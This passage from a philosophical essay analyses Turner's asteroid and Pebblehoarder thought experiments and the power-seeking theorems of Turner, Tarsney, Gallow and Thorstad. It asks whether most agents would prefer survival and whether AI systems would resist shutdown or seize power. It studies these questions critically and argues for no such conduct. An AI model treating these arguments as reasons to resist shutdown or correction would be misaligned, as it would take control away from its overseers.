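The same reasoning works with more than ten outcomes. If agents could choose among a thousand outcomes and the asteroid left one, 999 agents in 1,000 would lose something. The more an agent could have done, the less likely it is that the one remaining outcome is the one it wanted. Conversely, if an agent that was stuck with one outcome gains nine more, the news is good for 9 agents in 10. This fits the case of the people who grew up expecting the sun to explode and learn that it won't.

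XYZ, a Pebblehoarder, loses everything when the pebbles change to obsidian, while the typical loser in the calculation loses only 0.08. The difference arises because XYZ values only one outcome. If it gives 1 to the outcome with pebbles and 0 to all the others, including the new one with obsidian, the swap takes it from 1 to 0. Adding a few agents like XYZ would make the swap much worse for some, but it would still affect few agents. If everyone were a Pebblehoarder, they would all agree that the obsidian was a disaster, but only because they shared a goal. Turner would count this as value impact.

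Most events fall somewhere between the asteroid and the obsidian. An event could remove some of the ten outcomes and leave the rest:

| Outcomes left | Agents who lose something | Average best value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.91 |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 5 in 10 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 8 in 10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9 in 10 | 0.50 |

Agreement rises steadily in this example, with no gap in the middle. This counts against Turner's guess that any natural event will matter either to nearly all agents or to very few. The guess requires natural events to remove either almost all of an agent's options or almost none, and the example gives no reason to expect that. A closed airport, for instance, might well upset half the agents in a city.

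The table fits the average loss better than one might expect. Removing half the outcomes leaves half the agents worse off, but the average best value falls only from 0.91 to 0.83 because most agents have a decent alternative. Losses become large when very few outcomes are left, so events that are a *big* deal for many agents at once will be rarer than events that many agents would mind.

A reader asked Turner about a similar case, in which the reader was equally likely to choose either of two things until a pandemic made one of them impossible. He thought this loss would affect him personally but have no objective impact. Turner replied that being confined does have objective impact, along with some value impact, such as not being able to see one's family. Both have a point. Losing one plan out of many is like losing one outcome in ten, and most other agents wouldn't have wanted it anyway.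 But a pandemic that keeps people at home removes a great many plans at once, and almost anyone would lose something.

### Would cash matter on Pebblia?

When a reader objected that cash might be useless on Pebblia, Turner replied that resources matter because of the possibilities they create. Few agents would choose a banknote for its own sake. It is valuable because it adds outcomes to the list of ten. In a town with the right shops, $100 lets a human buy a present for a friend and lets XYZ buy pebbles. On Pebblia, it might add nothing to anyone's list.

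The value of natural resources depends on context too. Turner's settler might find hills full of ore that her tools can't extract, and the ore would be useless to her until she had better ones. Bostrom makes the more general point that a resource's value depends on what an agent can use it for, which depends on the available technology. He thinks an agent with mature technology could use time, space, matter and energy for almost any purpose, whereas an agent without it might not find it worthwhile to gather more than it has.

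Other agents are also part of the context. Bostrom's example is the mechanised loom, which made textile production more efficient. The Luddites, who wove by hand and expected the looms to make their skills worthless, may have had good reasons to oppose them. The looms gave mill owners more possibilities and weavers fewer. So Bostrom says whether a technology is a benefit depends on the society around it and on whose goals one has in mind.

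Turner gives his readers a puzzle that combines these effects. You win the lottery, spend most of the money on a majority stake in a major logging company, and two months later the company goes under. The win makes you better able to achieve nearly any goal. Buying the stake lets you decide what happens to a lot of trees, but you can no longer afford most of the other things you might have wanted, so the purchase helps with a few goals and hurts with many. When the company fails, you lose that control too and are left not much better off than before you bought the ticket. You would have felt the failure less if you had kept some of the money, because money can be exchanged for so many other things.

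The appeal to context saves the explanation but brings it close to the tautology that Turner had already admitted to. If cash matters wherever it opens up possibilities and doesn't matter wherever it fails to, no example could count against the claim. The explanation also leaves open whether anyone can tell in advance which things will matter in an unfamiliar place. Nobody could say whether dollars would be worth anything on a planet they knew nothing about. Energy is more likely to matter there, though an agent would need some means of using it. Continued existence is the most likely to matter, because an agent needs it before it can use anything else.

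## Which aliens would not agree?

The asteroid story depends on XYZ wanting pebbles for itself, needing a working body to collect them, and having more collecting to do. Turner writes that his exploding sun would matter to "almost any agent in your shoes". One way to test such a claim is to keep the alien on Earth, under the asteroid, and change one thing about it at a time.

### An alien that doesn't care what happens

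The simplest exception is an agent that values all outcomes equally, which Turner sets aside as contrived. He says that humans aren't like this and that people are unlikely to meet or build such an agent, because it wouldn't do much. He also expects indifferent goals to be very rare among possible goals, though that depends on how one counts them. His point about meeting such agents holds however one counts, because even if most possible goals were indifferent, people would only have to deal with agents that did things.

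An odd goal isn't necessarily contrived in this sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. If an asteroid were due on Tuesday, he wouldn't worry if it would only hurt him until midnight. But if it would kill him, he would also lose all the later days that aren't Tuesdays. He cares about those as much as anyone does, so he agrees with everyone else that dying would be bad.

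An alien that cares only about the colour of a star in another galaxy is a harder case. It does have a preference, since it would love the star to turn blue, but the asteroid doesn't make it any less able to get what it wants, because it could never affect the star. Turner's reply works here too, because no action is of use to this alien and so it would hardly act.

An agent that does nothing can still harm others who rely on it. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner (2020, posting as TurnTrout) mentions a goal that an AI would serve best by doing nothing, and says that this is not what people want but not catastrophic either. A reader called Pattern replied that switching a system that protects the Earth from asteroids to this goal could itself be a catastrophe. Turner's dismissal is still fair as a claim about which agents would mind the asteroid.

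### An alien that is glad of the asteroid

Some goals are negative, meaning they are for something not to exist. Suppose an alien on Earth wants only that nobody there is tortured. The asteroid kills the torturers along with their victims, so the alien gets what it wants. A reader, Andrew Jacob Sauer, raised this case with Turner and added that the strike would serve almost every other negative goal just as well.

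Part of Sauer's complaint was that the word "catastrophe" hid the difference between an asteroid, which at least ends suffering, and an AI that set out to harm people, which would be far worse. Turner replied that people can call outcomes catastrophes without thinking them all equally bad, just as they can call many outcomes good without thinking them all equally good. That is a reasonable defence of the word, but Turner doesn't deny there that the asteroid strike is good for the alien.

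A better reply is that good news can be a big deal too. People who grew up expecting the sun to explode would be overjoyed to learn that it won't, and Turner counts that as impact. So the alien and the humans could agree that the asteroid is a very big deal but disagree about whether anyone should stop it. The strike would count as impact for the alien only under a measure that includes gains as well as losses.

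This reply works only if the alien was failing to end torture. If it could have ended all torture by next week, the asteroid saves it only a week, which is hardly a big deal. If it was powerless, the asteroid achieves something it never could have. In the earlier example with ten outcomes, no agent could welcome the asteroid because every agent could already bring about its favourite outcome. Real agents often can't, so some of them will welcome events that destroy nearly everything.

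Most known agents want several things, so an event's good and bad effects can cancel out for them. Suppose an alien scores pebble collecting and the absence of torture from 0 to 1. Today collecting scores 0.9, but torture is common, so its absence scores 0.1. After the asteroid strike, collecting falls to 0 and the absence of torture rises to 1. The alien's total stays the same if it weights the two goals equally, but falls by 0.72 if it gives nine-tenths of the weight to pebbles.

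Knowing that survival would help with one of an agent's goals isn't enough to conclude that the agent is likely to try to preserve itself. In discussing the claim that AI systems will resist being turned off, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that we would also need to know the agent's other goals and how heavily each one counts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

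Thorstad's objection targets predictions about what agents will *do*, while Turner's stories are about what agents would *mind*. A man who won't rob a bank can still be very upset to lose his savings. The objection therefore weakens the asteroid story less than it weakens forecasts of AI systems seizing power. Mixed goals weaken Turner's claim only when the asteroid badly damages some of an agent's goals and greatly helps others that weigh about as much. Few humans have goals balanced like that. The strike would end all torture and disease, but most people care more about other things continuing to exist.

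### An alien that counts everyone's pebbles

Turner argues that XYZ would mind the asteroid because nobody can hoard pebbles when dead. But this assumes that XYZ wants to hoard them itself. Suppose instead that it wants as many pebble collections as possible to exist, and doesn't care who owns them. Suppose also that there are a million Pebblehoarders with ten collections each, and that nearly all of them are safe on Pebblia.

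- If XYZ cares about its own collections, its death takes it from ten to none.
- If XYZ cares about all collections, its death takes the total from 10,000,000 to 9,999,990, a loss of one part in a million.

The impartial XYZ would rather die than let eleven collections on Pebblia go to ruin. It has some reason to avoid the asteroid, but being hit wouldn't be a big deal for it. Turner drew this distinction when he asked how a Pebblehoarder colony would react to the news that Pebblia's pebbles had turned to obsidian, but he didn't apply it to the asteroid.

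Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters also care about heaps in this way. In *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, their philosophers hold that the only justified reason to eat is to sort pebbles. When the Pebblesorters understood that 91 was an incorrect number, they scattered even the original heap that their leader Biko had made from 91 different gemstones, although some regretted it. They care about which heaps exist, whoever made them. A Pebblesorter who took this seriously would eat or dodge an asteroid only insofar as its survival meant more correct heaps.

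Elsewhere Turner does discuss goals that refer to whoever has them, which he calls indexical. In his example, two agents each get a reward for drinking coffee. Their goals are worded identically, but each wants the coffee for itself, so they compete. If both simply wanted coffee to be drunk, by anyone, they would not compete. He then imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, who both want power. Ogre could achieve more if Giant were not around to use the resources, so an asteroid that hit only Giant would benefit Ogre. Whether XYZ minds an asteroid that hits XYZ also depends on whether its goal is indexical.

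The best reply is that an impartial agent may be hard to replace. A doctor who only wants the sick to recover has little reason to fear death in a city with thousands of doctors, but strong reason if she is the only doctor on an island. If XYZ were the last Pebblehoarder anywhere, or far better at the work than all the others together, its death would prevent nearly all future collections. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the usual argument for survival carefully, saying that the living have at least some power to pursue their goals while the dead have none. That is true of every impartial agent, but its share of the power to achieve its goals could be almost all or one part in a million.

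This reply defends the asteroid story for a lone agent, but not for a group of agents that share a goal. I don't think the shared-goal case is contrived, because ordinary goals have this form. Somebody who wants malaria gone needn't care who gets rid of it. An agent like this would be calm about its own death but horrified by an event that killed everyone working on the problem.

### An alien that has finished

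Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to survive if its final goal "extends some way into the future", because surviving lets it do more for that goal. Suppose a Pebblehoarder wanted one perfect collection, made it, and locked it in a vault on Pebblia before travelling to Earth. It has nothing left to do, so it isn't clear how the asteroid would make it worse off.

Bostrom has an answer in a footnote about an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent will keep testing unless some other action has a higher expected value. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* similarly finds that even if an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, pursuing them rationally creates a bias towards choices that leave less to chance.

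This shows that the finished Pebblehoarder has a reason to live, but the reason may be weak. If it is already 99.9% sure that its collection is perfect and safe, a lifetime of checking can raise its confidence by at most a tenth of a percentage point. It would step aside if it lost nothing by doing so, but it wouldn't give up much to be saved.

Guarding is different from checking because it can prevent a loss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the collection, and that the Pebblehoarder could prevent this by going home to stand watch. Without a guard, the collection has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century, so the asteroid would be a big deal after all. Very few things stay safe unguarded, so the reply is stronger than the paperclip example suggests. An alien that has finished its goal is an exception to Turner's conclusion only if the goal is secure without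 a guard.

An alien might care only about something in the past, such as whether its ancestors kept their promises. They either did or didn't, and nothing that happens now, including an asteroid impact, can change that. The alien therefore has no reason to do anything, so Turner can set it aside along with the indifferent alien.

Goals that are partly about the past are much more common, and Turner and one of his readers, Martín Soto, disagreed about how much they matter to humans. Turner argued that human values are not so delicate that one event could ruin them. If they were, he wrote, people might learn that something had once happened and find the whole universe partly ruined for ever, which didn't sound realistic to him. Soto replied that it did to him, given how people feel about extreme suffering and events like the Holocaust. He thought that people can go on improving the future while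 the past still counts as a large loss in the total.

Soto seems right about how people feel, but this doesn't affect the asteroid example. If past suffering counts as minus 1,000, it does so whether or not the asteroid arrives, so the difference in value between the two futures stays the same. Only an agent that cares about nothing except the past would be indifferent to the asteroid.

### An alien with a different body

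The aliens discussed so far have had unusual goals, but an alien could also want what a human wants but be built differently. A large asteroid kills many creatures slowly, because dust blocks the sunlight and their food disappears. A robot on the sea floor with its own power supply might lose very little. How much an agent needs a part of its body can also change during its life. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. A disease that destroyed that part would be a disaster for a swimming larva but wouldn't matter to a settled one.

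Lifespans differ too. An asteroid due tomorrow is no threat to a creature that will die of old age tonight. If the asteroid hits now, a creature with one hour left to live and a creature with ten thousand years left both lose their whole future, so they lose the same share of their remaining lives but very different amounts of time.

Backups do the most to change what an agent counts as high impact. A program that saved a copy of itself on the Moon this morning loses only a few hours of memories when the asteroid hits. Omohundro's chess robot, which has copies on other planets, is in the same position. Bostrom thinks that for software that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly, preserving any particular body or machine need not matter much, and keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A group of such agents might be hard to divide into separate individuals,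 and for some purposes it would make more sense to count goals than bodies. Gallow's results fit Bostrom's view of goals, since he finds a bias towards keeping one's desires even when they are random.

An agent like that would have disasters of its own. If an error quietly changed the goal stored in every copy, every machine would still be running, but none would be pursuing the original goal. For this agent, the error would be far worse than the asteroid. Its human neighbours might not notice anything, at least until the machines began to act differently.

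Turner can reply that he never meant to compare bodies. An agent "in your shoes" shares your vantage point and differs from you only in what it wants. The reply is sound, because a thought experiment about goals should hold everything else fixed, but it narrows the conclusion. The story then supports the claim that an agent with alien goals *in a human's situation* would mind the asteroid, but not the claim that an actual alien, or a program with copies in four data centres, would. To judge those cases, we would first have to find out what the agent's body needs and what the agent could replace.

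### How many agents have to agree?

If some agents mind an impact and others don't, anyone who calls it objective has to say how many must mind. Turner declined to name a cutoff when a reader asked, because he thought the answer would usually be obvious.

The PhD place and the gift voucher are difficult cases for this answer because, like tickets, licences, keys and job offers, they help some agents and not others. If the holder could sell the voucher, it would be nearly as good as cash, and nearly any agent in the town would be glad to have it. Changing one line in the shop's conditions would therefore raise the share of agents the voucher helps from moderate to almost all.

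Some natural events also matter to some agents and not others. An epidemic can kill most humans without harming any robots. A severe solar storm could wreck the electronics an AI runs on and cause serious trouble for humans, but leave trout unharmed. Turner can again consider only agents with the same kind of body, and an epidemic matters to almost any agent with a human body. The share of agents that agree is then high, but only because the agents that would have disagreed are left out.

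A designer could also stop sorting impacts into two categories and measure impact by the share of agents affected, whether that is 98% or 30%. This seems the best answer, but it needs a way of counting agents. Suppose a designer lists ten goals, three of which are playing chess, playing cards and playing video games. A voucher for a games shop helps with three of the ten, or 30%. A colleague could just as correctly count those three as one goal, playing games, and then the voucher helps with one goal in eight, or 12.5%.

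The asteroid damages every goal on both lists, so each designer gives it 100%. Counting differently changes the voucher's score but not the asteroid's. Turner's intuition that the answer is usually obvious is therefore right for extreme cases but doesn't help with the cases in between.

### Can a loss be equally big for two agents?

The share of agents affected doesn't measure how badly each one is affected. To include that, a designer would have to compare a human's loss with XYZ's, but utility functions have no common scale. Multiplying all of XYZ's utilities by ten wouldn't change its choices, so those choices can't show whether a pebble is worth 1 or 10 to it. Economists face the same difficulty when they weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

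A designer can choose a rule that puts both agents on one scale, but different rules give different answers. In this invented example, XYZ and a human novelist each face five possible futures, and the numbers show how good each future is for each of them.

| Future | XYZ | Novelist |
|---|---|---|
| The asteroid strikes | 0 | 0 |
| The pebble quarry floods | 0 | 40 |
| An ordinary year | 50 | 40 |
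| The quarry does very well | 100 | 40 |
| The quarry does very well and the novel is a triumph | 100 | 100 |

Both expect an ordinary year, then learn that the asteroid is coming. XYZ drops by 50 and the novelist by 40.

One rule rescales each agent's values so that its worst possible future is 0 and its best is 100. The numbers in the table are already on that scale, so under this rule the asteroid is a bigger deal for XYZ, by 50 to 40.

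Another rule divides each agent's loss by the *standard deviation* of its fortunes across the five futures. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the numbers from their average. It is about 44.7 for XYZ, whose fortunes vary widely with the quarry, and 32 for the novelist, who does equally well in three of the five futures. The result is 50/44.7, or about 1.12, for XYZ and 40/32, or 1.25, for the novelist. By this rule the asteroid is a bigger deal for the novelist.

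Only the rule differs between the two calculations. Each rule also has odd consequences. If the best-and-worst rule has to include a very unlikely future in which the novelist becomes immortal, worth 1,000 to her, her loss shrinks from 40 points out of 100 to 4, although her prospects have barely changed.

If we measure the fraction of its prospects that each agent loses, the asteroid is equally bad for XYZ and the novelist, but only if death is the zero point. XYZ goes from 50 to 0 and the novelist from 40 to 0, so both lose everything, as do the short-lived and long-lived creatures. But if the novelist thinks a life of torture would be worse than death, and would put it at −100, a designer might reasonably measure from there. She then drops from 140 points above the worst outcome to 100, a loss of 29%.

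Turner's supporters can reply that he never needed the comparison. He asks how big a deal the asteroid is from each character's point of view, and each can answer by comparing the strike with the other things that might happen to them. For both XYZ and the novelist, nothing in the table is worse. That is enough to show that both would call the strike a big deal, without claiming that they would call it *equally* big, which has no meaning until somebody picks a rule for comparing the two.

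A machine that has to act on a judgment of impact needs a rule for comparing a small loss to many agents with a large loss to a few. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested checking that none of a large set of utility functions depends much on whether the AI is on, but "much" needs a scale for every function in the set. Adding up the losses has the same problem, because one function with very large numbers could outweigh all the others. Somebody has to choose the rule, and the alien stories give no reason to prefer one to another.

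## Do theorems show that most agents would agree?

To claim that almost any agent would mind the asteroid, we need a way to count agents, and the games voucher's share depended on how a designer listed the goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) avoid relying on such a list. They take a goal, shuffle which situations it rewards, and ask which choice is best for most of the shuffled versions. This gives "most" an exact meaning and lets them prove theorems.

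### The asteroid as a four-state model

They use *Markov decision processes*, the standard model for machines that learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, and the agent picks an action in each one. The current state and action alone determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1/2, each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. If γ is close to 1, the agent is patient and cares mainly about its long-run average reward.

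A small invented version of the asteroid story needs only four states.

| State | Where XYZ can be at the next step |
|---|---|
| Under the asteroid | Dead, or at the quarry |
| Dead | Dead |
| At the quarry | At the quarry, or on the beach |
| On the beach | On the beach, or at the quarry |

XYZ starts under the asteroid. If it stays put, it is dead from the next step onwards, but if it steps aside, it reaches the quarry and can then go back and forth as it likes. XYZ's goals are represented only in the reward function, not in the table, and a reward function may give any number to any state, including being dead.

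### POWER

In this model, attainable utility becomes *optimal value*, the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent can collect from where it stands. For a reward function R and a state s, the symbol for it is V\*(s). Turner and colleagues average it over many reward functions to define a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over being where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total into an amount per step, which stops POWER from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

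Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead XYZ receives the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so being dead has a POWER of 1/2. From the quarry, XYZ can spend every later step in whichever of the two places it prefers. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so the quarry has a POWER of 2/3. Both values are the same for every γ between 0 and 1.

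The ten-outcome example used the same arithmetic and has the same weakness, because its answer depends on whose goals go into the average. If every agent in the average wants only to be dead, being dead has the greatest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues point this out, and it is why they also count shuffles.

### What "most" means

A reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues treat a claim as true for most reward functions if, for every reward function, the claim holds for at least as many arrangements of its numbers across the states as the opposite claim does.

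Suppose XYZ's four numbers are 10, 8, 1 and 0, which can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A patient XYZ compares the number for being dead with the larger of the numbers for the quarry and the beach. An impatient XYZ, with γ at 1/2, also minds spending a step at the quarry on the way to the beach.

| Number for being dead | Patient XYZ: steps aside / stays | Impatient XYZ: steps aside / stays |
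|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| 8 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 |
| 1 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| All 24 versions | 16 / 8 | 14 / 10 |

The two versions of XYZ differ only in the row where being dead is worth 8. If the beach is worth 10 and the quarry 1, the impatient XYZ gets 11 by stepping aside (1 + 5 + 2.5 + …) and 16 by dying (8 + 4 + 2 + …). The patient XYZ would accept the quarry to reach the beach.

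Stepping aside is better in at least as many versions as staying put, whatever the four numbers and however impatient the agent. Suppose that in some version XYZ does better by staying put. Then being dead must be worth more than the quarry, because XYZ could have stepped aside and stayed at the quarry for ever. Swapping those two numbers gives a version in which XYZ can step aside and collect the larger number for ever, so stepping aside is better. Each version in which staying put is better therefore has a partner in which stepping aside is better, and no two versions share a partner.

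Turner and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose the courses of events open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of everything open to it after another. As long as the two actions lead to parts of the world that the agent can't reach in other ways, the action with more options is best for at least as many shuffles as the other. They prove a similar result for POWER. They also show that, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, most shuffles make it best to avoid ending up in any given state for ever. Death in the video game Pac-Man is such a state, because the game stops there, while a living player can reach thousands of other endings. So most reward functions favour staying alive, although hardly any resemble the game's real scoring.

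"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, because a tie satisfies the definition. If the four numbers are 1, 1, 1 and 0 and XYZ is impatient, one version favours stepping aside, one favours staying and two are indifferent. But majorities can be very large. If a patient XYZ could settle in any of 99 places and no two rewards were equal, only one shuffle of the rewards in 100 would favour death. Turner and colleagues expected incentives to be stronger in more complex environments, but they left open whether more symmetries guarantee this.

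### What the count adds to the pebble story

The theorem replaces step 5 of the argument, the move from XYZ to almost any agent, with a proof about shares of goals. The majority comes from the layout of the states, so the proof doesn't rely on anyone's sense of what a robot would feel.

The count still ignores the size of a loss. If the quarry is worth 10 to an agent, being dead is worth 8 and the beach is worth 0, then a patient agent loses 2 per step by dying. If being dead is worth 0 and the beach 8, it loses 10. Each version adds one to the count. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will likewise tend not to break a vase straight away, since that strictly reduces its options. So the count favours both leaving the vase alone and dodging the asteroid, and it doesn't show that only one of these is a big deal.

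POWER measures the size of gains, but the option with more POWER may not be the one most agents prefer. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Suppose three agents would gain 0, 0 and 9 from going left, and 1 each from going right. The average gain is higher on the left, but two of the three do better on the right. This is the earlier problem of weighing small losses to many against a large loss to a few, and the theorems don't solve it.

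One of their results does connect POWER with big deals. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step each way, their POWER can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.01. For a patient agent, a large fall in POWER therefore has to involve something it can't quickly undo, such as dying, rather than being on the beach instead of at the quarry.

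The theorems are also limited to agents that always choose the best available plan, in a finite world whose current state they can see. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say that most real tasks involve hidden information and that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated tasks.

The requirement for an exact copy is also strict. Suppose XYZ has a 1% chance of tripping and dying as it steps aside. Then no plan that starts with stepping aside has a certain outcome, so these plans no longer include a copy of certain death, and the theorem doesn't apply. The conclusion still holds, because a patient XYZ that prefers the quarry or the beach to being dead would rather have a 99% chance of getting there than none. So the conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

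### Which situations count as different?

The size of the majority depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller treats the quarry and the beach as one state called "alive", XYZ has one way to live and one way to die, so the count splits evenly. The 16 to 8 result depends on treating them as separate states that a goal could value differently.

Thorstad uses this to object to the theorems. He imagines replacing an AI's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the AI could do outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to enter.

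Thorstad thinks either reply to this raises a problem. Accepting the result means admitting that telling AI systems about Dreamland would easily fix the danger that they resist shutdown. The other reply is that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this abandons the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive in the first place.

The objection applies to the alien stories when they compare one kind of life with another. Suppose XYZ can choose between freedom, where it can visit a quarry or a beach, and a locked cell, where it can look at any of 1,000 pictures. If each picture is a separate state and no two rewards are equal, 1,000 of every 1,002 shuffles make the cell better for a patient XYZ. Few people would conclude from this that most aliens want to go to prison. The objection has less force against the asteroid example, because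 a dead agent can't choose between states, however many there are.

Goals about whole histories cause a similar problem. In the theorems, rewards depend on states, but an agent might care about how a state came about, as a pilgrim cares about having walked. Suppose XYZ is pinned under fallen rocks and can only raise its left or right arm at each step, while a free XYZ can go to the quarry or the beach. Over ten steps, each has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. If a goal gives each of the 2,048 sequences its own value, then across all the ways of shuffling those values, the best sequence is a pinned one as often as a free one, so there is no majority for freedom.

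The majority returns if goals depend only on where XYZ has been and not on the arm movements, because a pinned XYZ has only one possible history of positions, while a free one has 1,024. So agreement requires an assumption about what goals depend on, and the shuffles don't justify it. Turner thinks that people often care more about the state of the universe than about its exact history. That is plausible for people, but it is a claim about their values, and the stories were meant to avoid such claims.

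This problem can affect the asteroid example too. In a Markov decision process, a dead agent formally still has all its actions, and each of them leads back to being dead. A modeller who scored sequences of actions would find as many after death as before it. This is a flaw in the model, since a real dead robot can't act, but the modeller has to notice it.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow allows desires to be about everything in a possible world, including which choice the agent made. He assumes that we have no reason to expect a random agent to like one world more than another. He also assumes that how much the agent likes a world is as likely to be above our expectation by a given amount as below it by that amount, and that learning how much it likes some worlds gives us no information about the rest. He proves that, under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer the first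 of any two acts as the second.

This doesn't contradict the worked example, because stepping aside there leads to a further choice, and Gallow finds that random agents lean towards acts that allow more choices later. In one of his cases, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be its favourite, the agent takes the first prize only one time in ten.

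However, he distinguishes this from a tendency to stay alive. Suppose an agent can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death, and faces the same choice after every round it survives. If there are at most ten rounds, it has eleven plans, from playing none to playing all ten. Only one of them avoids playing, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play. If it plays all ten rounds, it has about a 16% chance of surviving.

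Gallow's result is compatible with the asteroid story, because dying leaves XYZ no later choices and it loses almost nothing by stepping aside. But the result counts against a general rule that random agents protect themselves, since they may risk their lives to reach more choices. Gallow also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

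Like Thorstad in his bank robbery example, Gallow separates what an agent would find valuable to have from what it would find rational to pursue. Turner's stories depend only on the first. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal means, which may or may not be making the goal more probable.

### Survival and other kinds of power

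In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea that Gallow and Thorstad criticise. He also imagines an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about how those goals arise. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, that no range of goals is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, but not that its values for different outcomes are independent.

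For Tarsney, a situation gives an agent more power if it offers a wider set of *lotteries*, which are assignments of probabilities to final outcomes. A dead agent has only one lottery left. A living agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others. Tarsney proves that if a living agent can shift the probabilities at least slightly in every direction, then with probability 1 it will prefer to be alive.

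Suppose that if XYZ dies, the quarry has a 50% chance of being full of pebbles next year, a 30% chance of being half full and a 20% chance of being empty. If XYZ could shift any of these chances by one percentage point while alive, it could do better alive than dead, whether it likes full, half-full or empty quarries.

This is much stronger than a majority because Tarsney assumes that a dead agent and an idle one leave the world in the same condition, whereas in the four-state model a goal can reward being dead for its own sake. Tarsney's assumption fails for the alien that wants an end to torture, because the asteroid would kill the torturers and an idle alien would leave them alive.

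The proof doesn't show that the loss is large. If a full quarry is worth 1 to XYZ and an empty one 0, raising the probability of a full quarry by one percentage point is worth only 0.01. Tarsney shows that such an agent would accept some sufficiently small risk to stay in the better position, but not how large a risk it would accept. Nearly every agent could therefore agree that dying is worse than living, even if many of them would barely mind dying.

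He also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. In his example, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely, or triple the weight of one outcome and leave the other weights unchanged. The results with four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Triple the weight of one |
|---|---|---|
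| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Most agents will choose to rule out the worst outcome if most are easy to please, or to make the best outcome more likely if most are hard to please. Shuffling an agent's values among the outcomes doesn't show which kind of agent is more common, so for choices like this somebody has to decide what distribution of goals to use.

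The choice of distribution matters less at the extremes of power. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, will tempt most agents unless they would have to give up a great deal to get it or their prospects are already very good. The asteroid is the opposite extreme, since it leaves an agent with no power. Agents who disagree about whether to rule out a bad outcome or make a good one more likely can still agree that doing either is better than doing neither.

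### Do real agents resemble random ones?

None of this shows that any actual agent has shuffled goals. Thorstad considers an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less. Most shuffles of its values would make it resist being shut down, but it would choose shutdown under its actual values. He thinks the shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

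He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways of shuffling the values so that he favours crime, but doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. He expects a capable system with reasonable training to be no more likely than he was to learn its values backwards.

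Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, but the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment. He also objects that the agents in such arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet are modeled with simple forms of reward learning, which capture only a small part of human thinking.

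Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say that counting every shuffle equally is a choice, and that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice. They also accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to pick out the ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. He argues that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

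Turner later warned that his earlier writing on these subjects had treated reward functions as specifying goals, which he now calls a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works. During training, a reward often acts like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system, and the resulting system needn't have the reward as its goal. A theorem about what is best under a reward function therefore doesn't directly predict what a system trained with that function will do.

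These objections hardly affect the story of XYZ, whose goal Turner stipulated, but they limit what "most agents" can mean. The theorems describe most of the goals on a list of shuffles, and the agents that exist could all have goals from the remaining minority. If engineers built only robots that liked being switched off, staying on would still serve most possible goals better, but no actual robot would have one of those goals.

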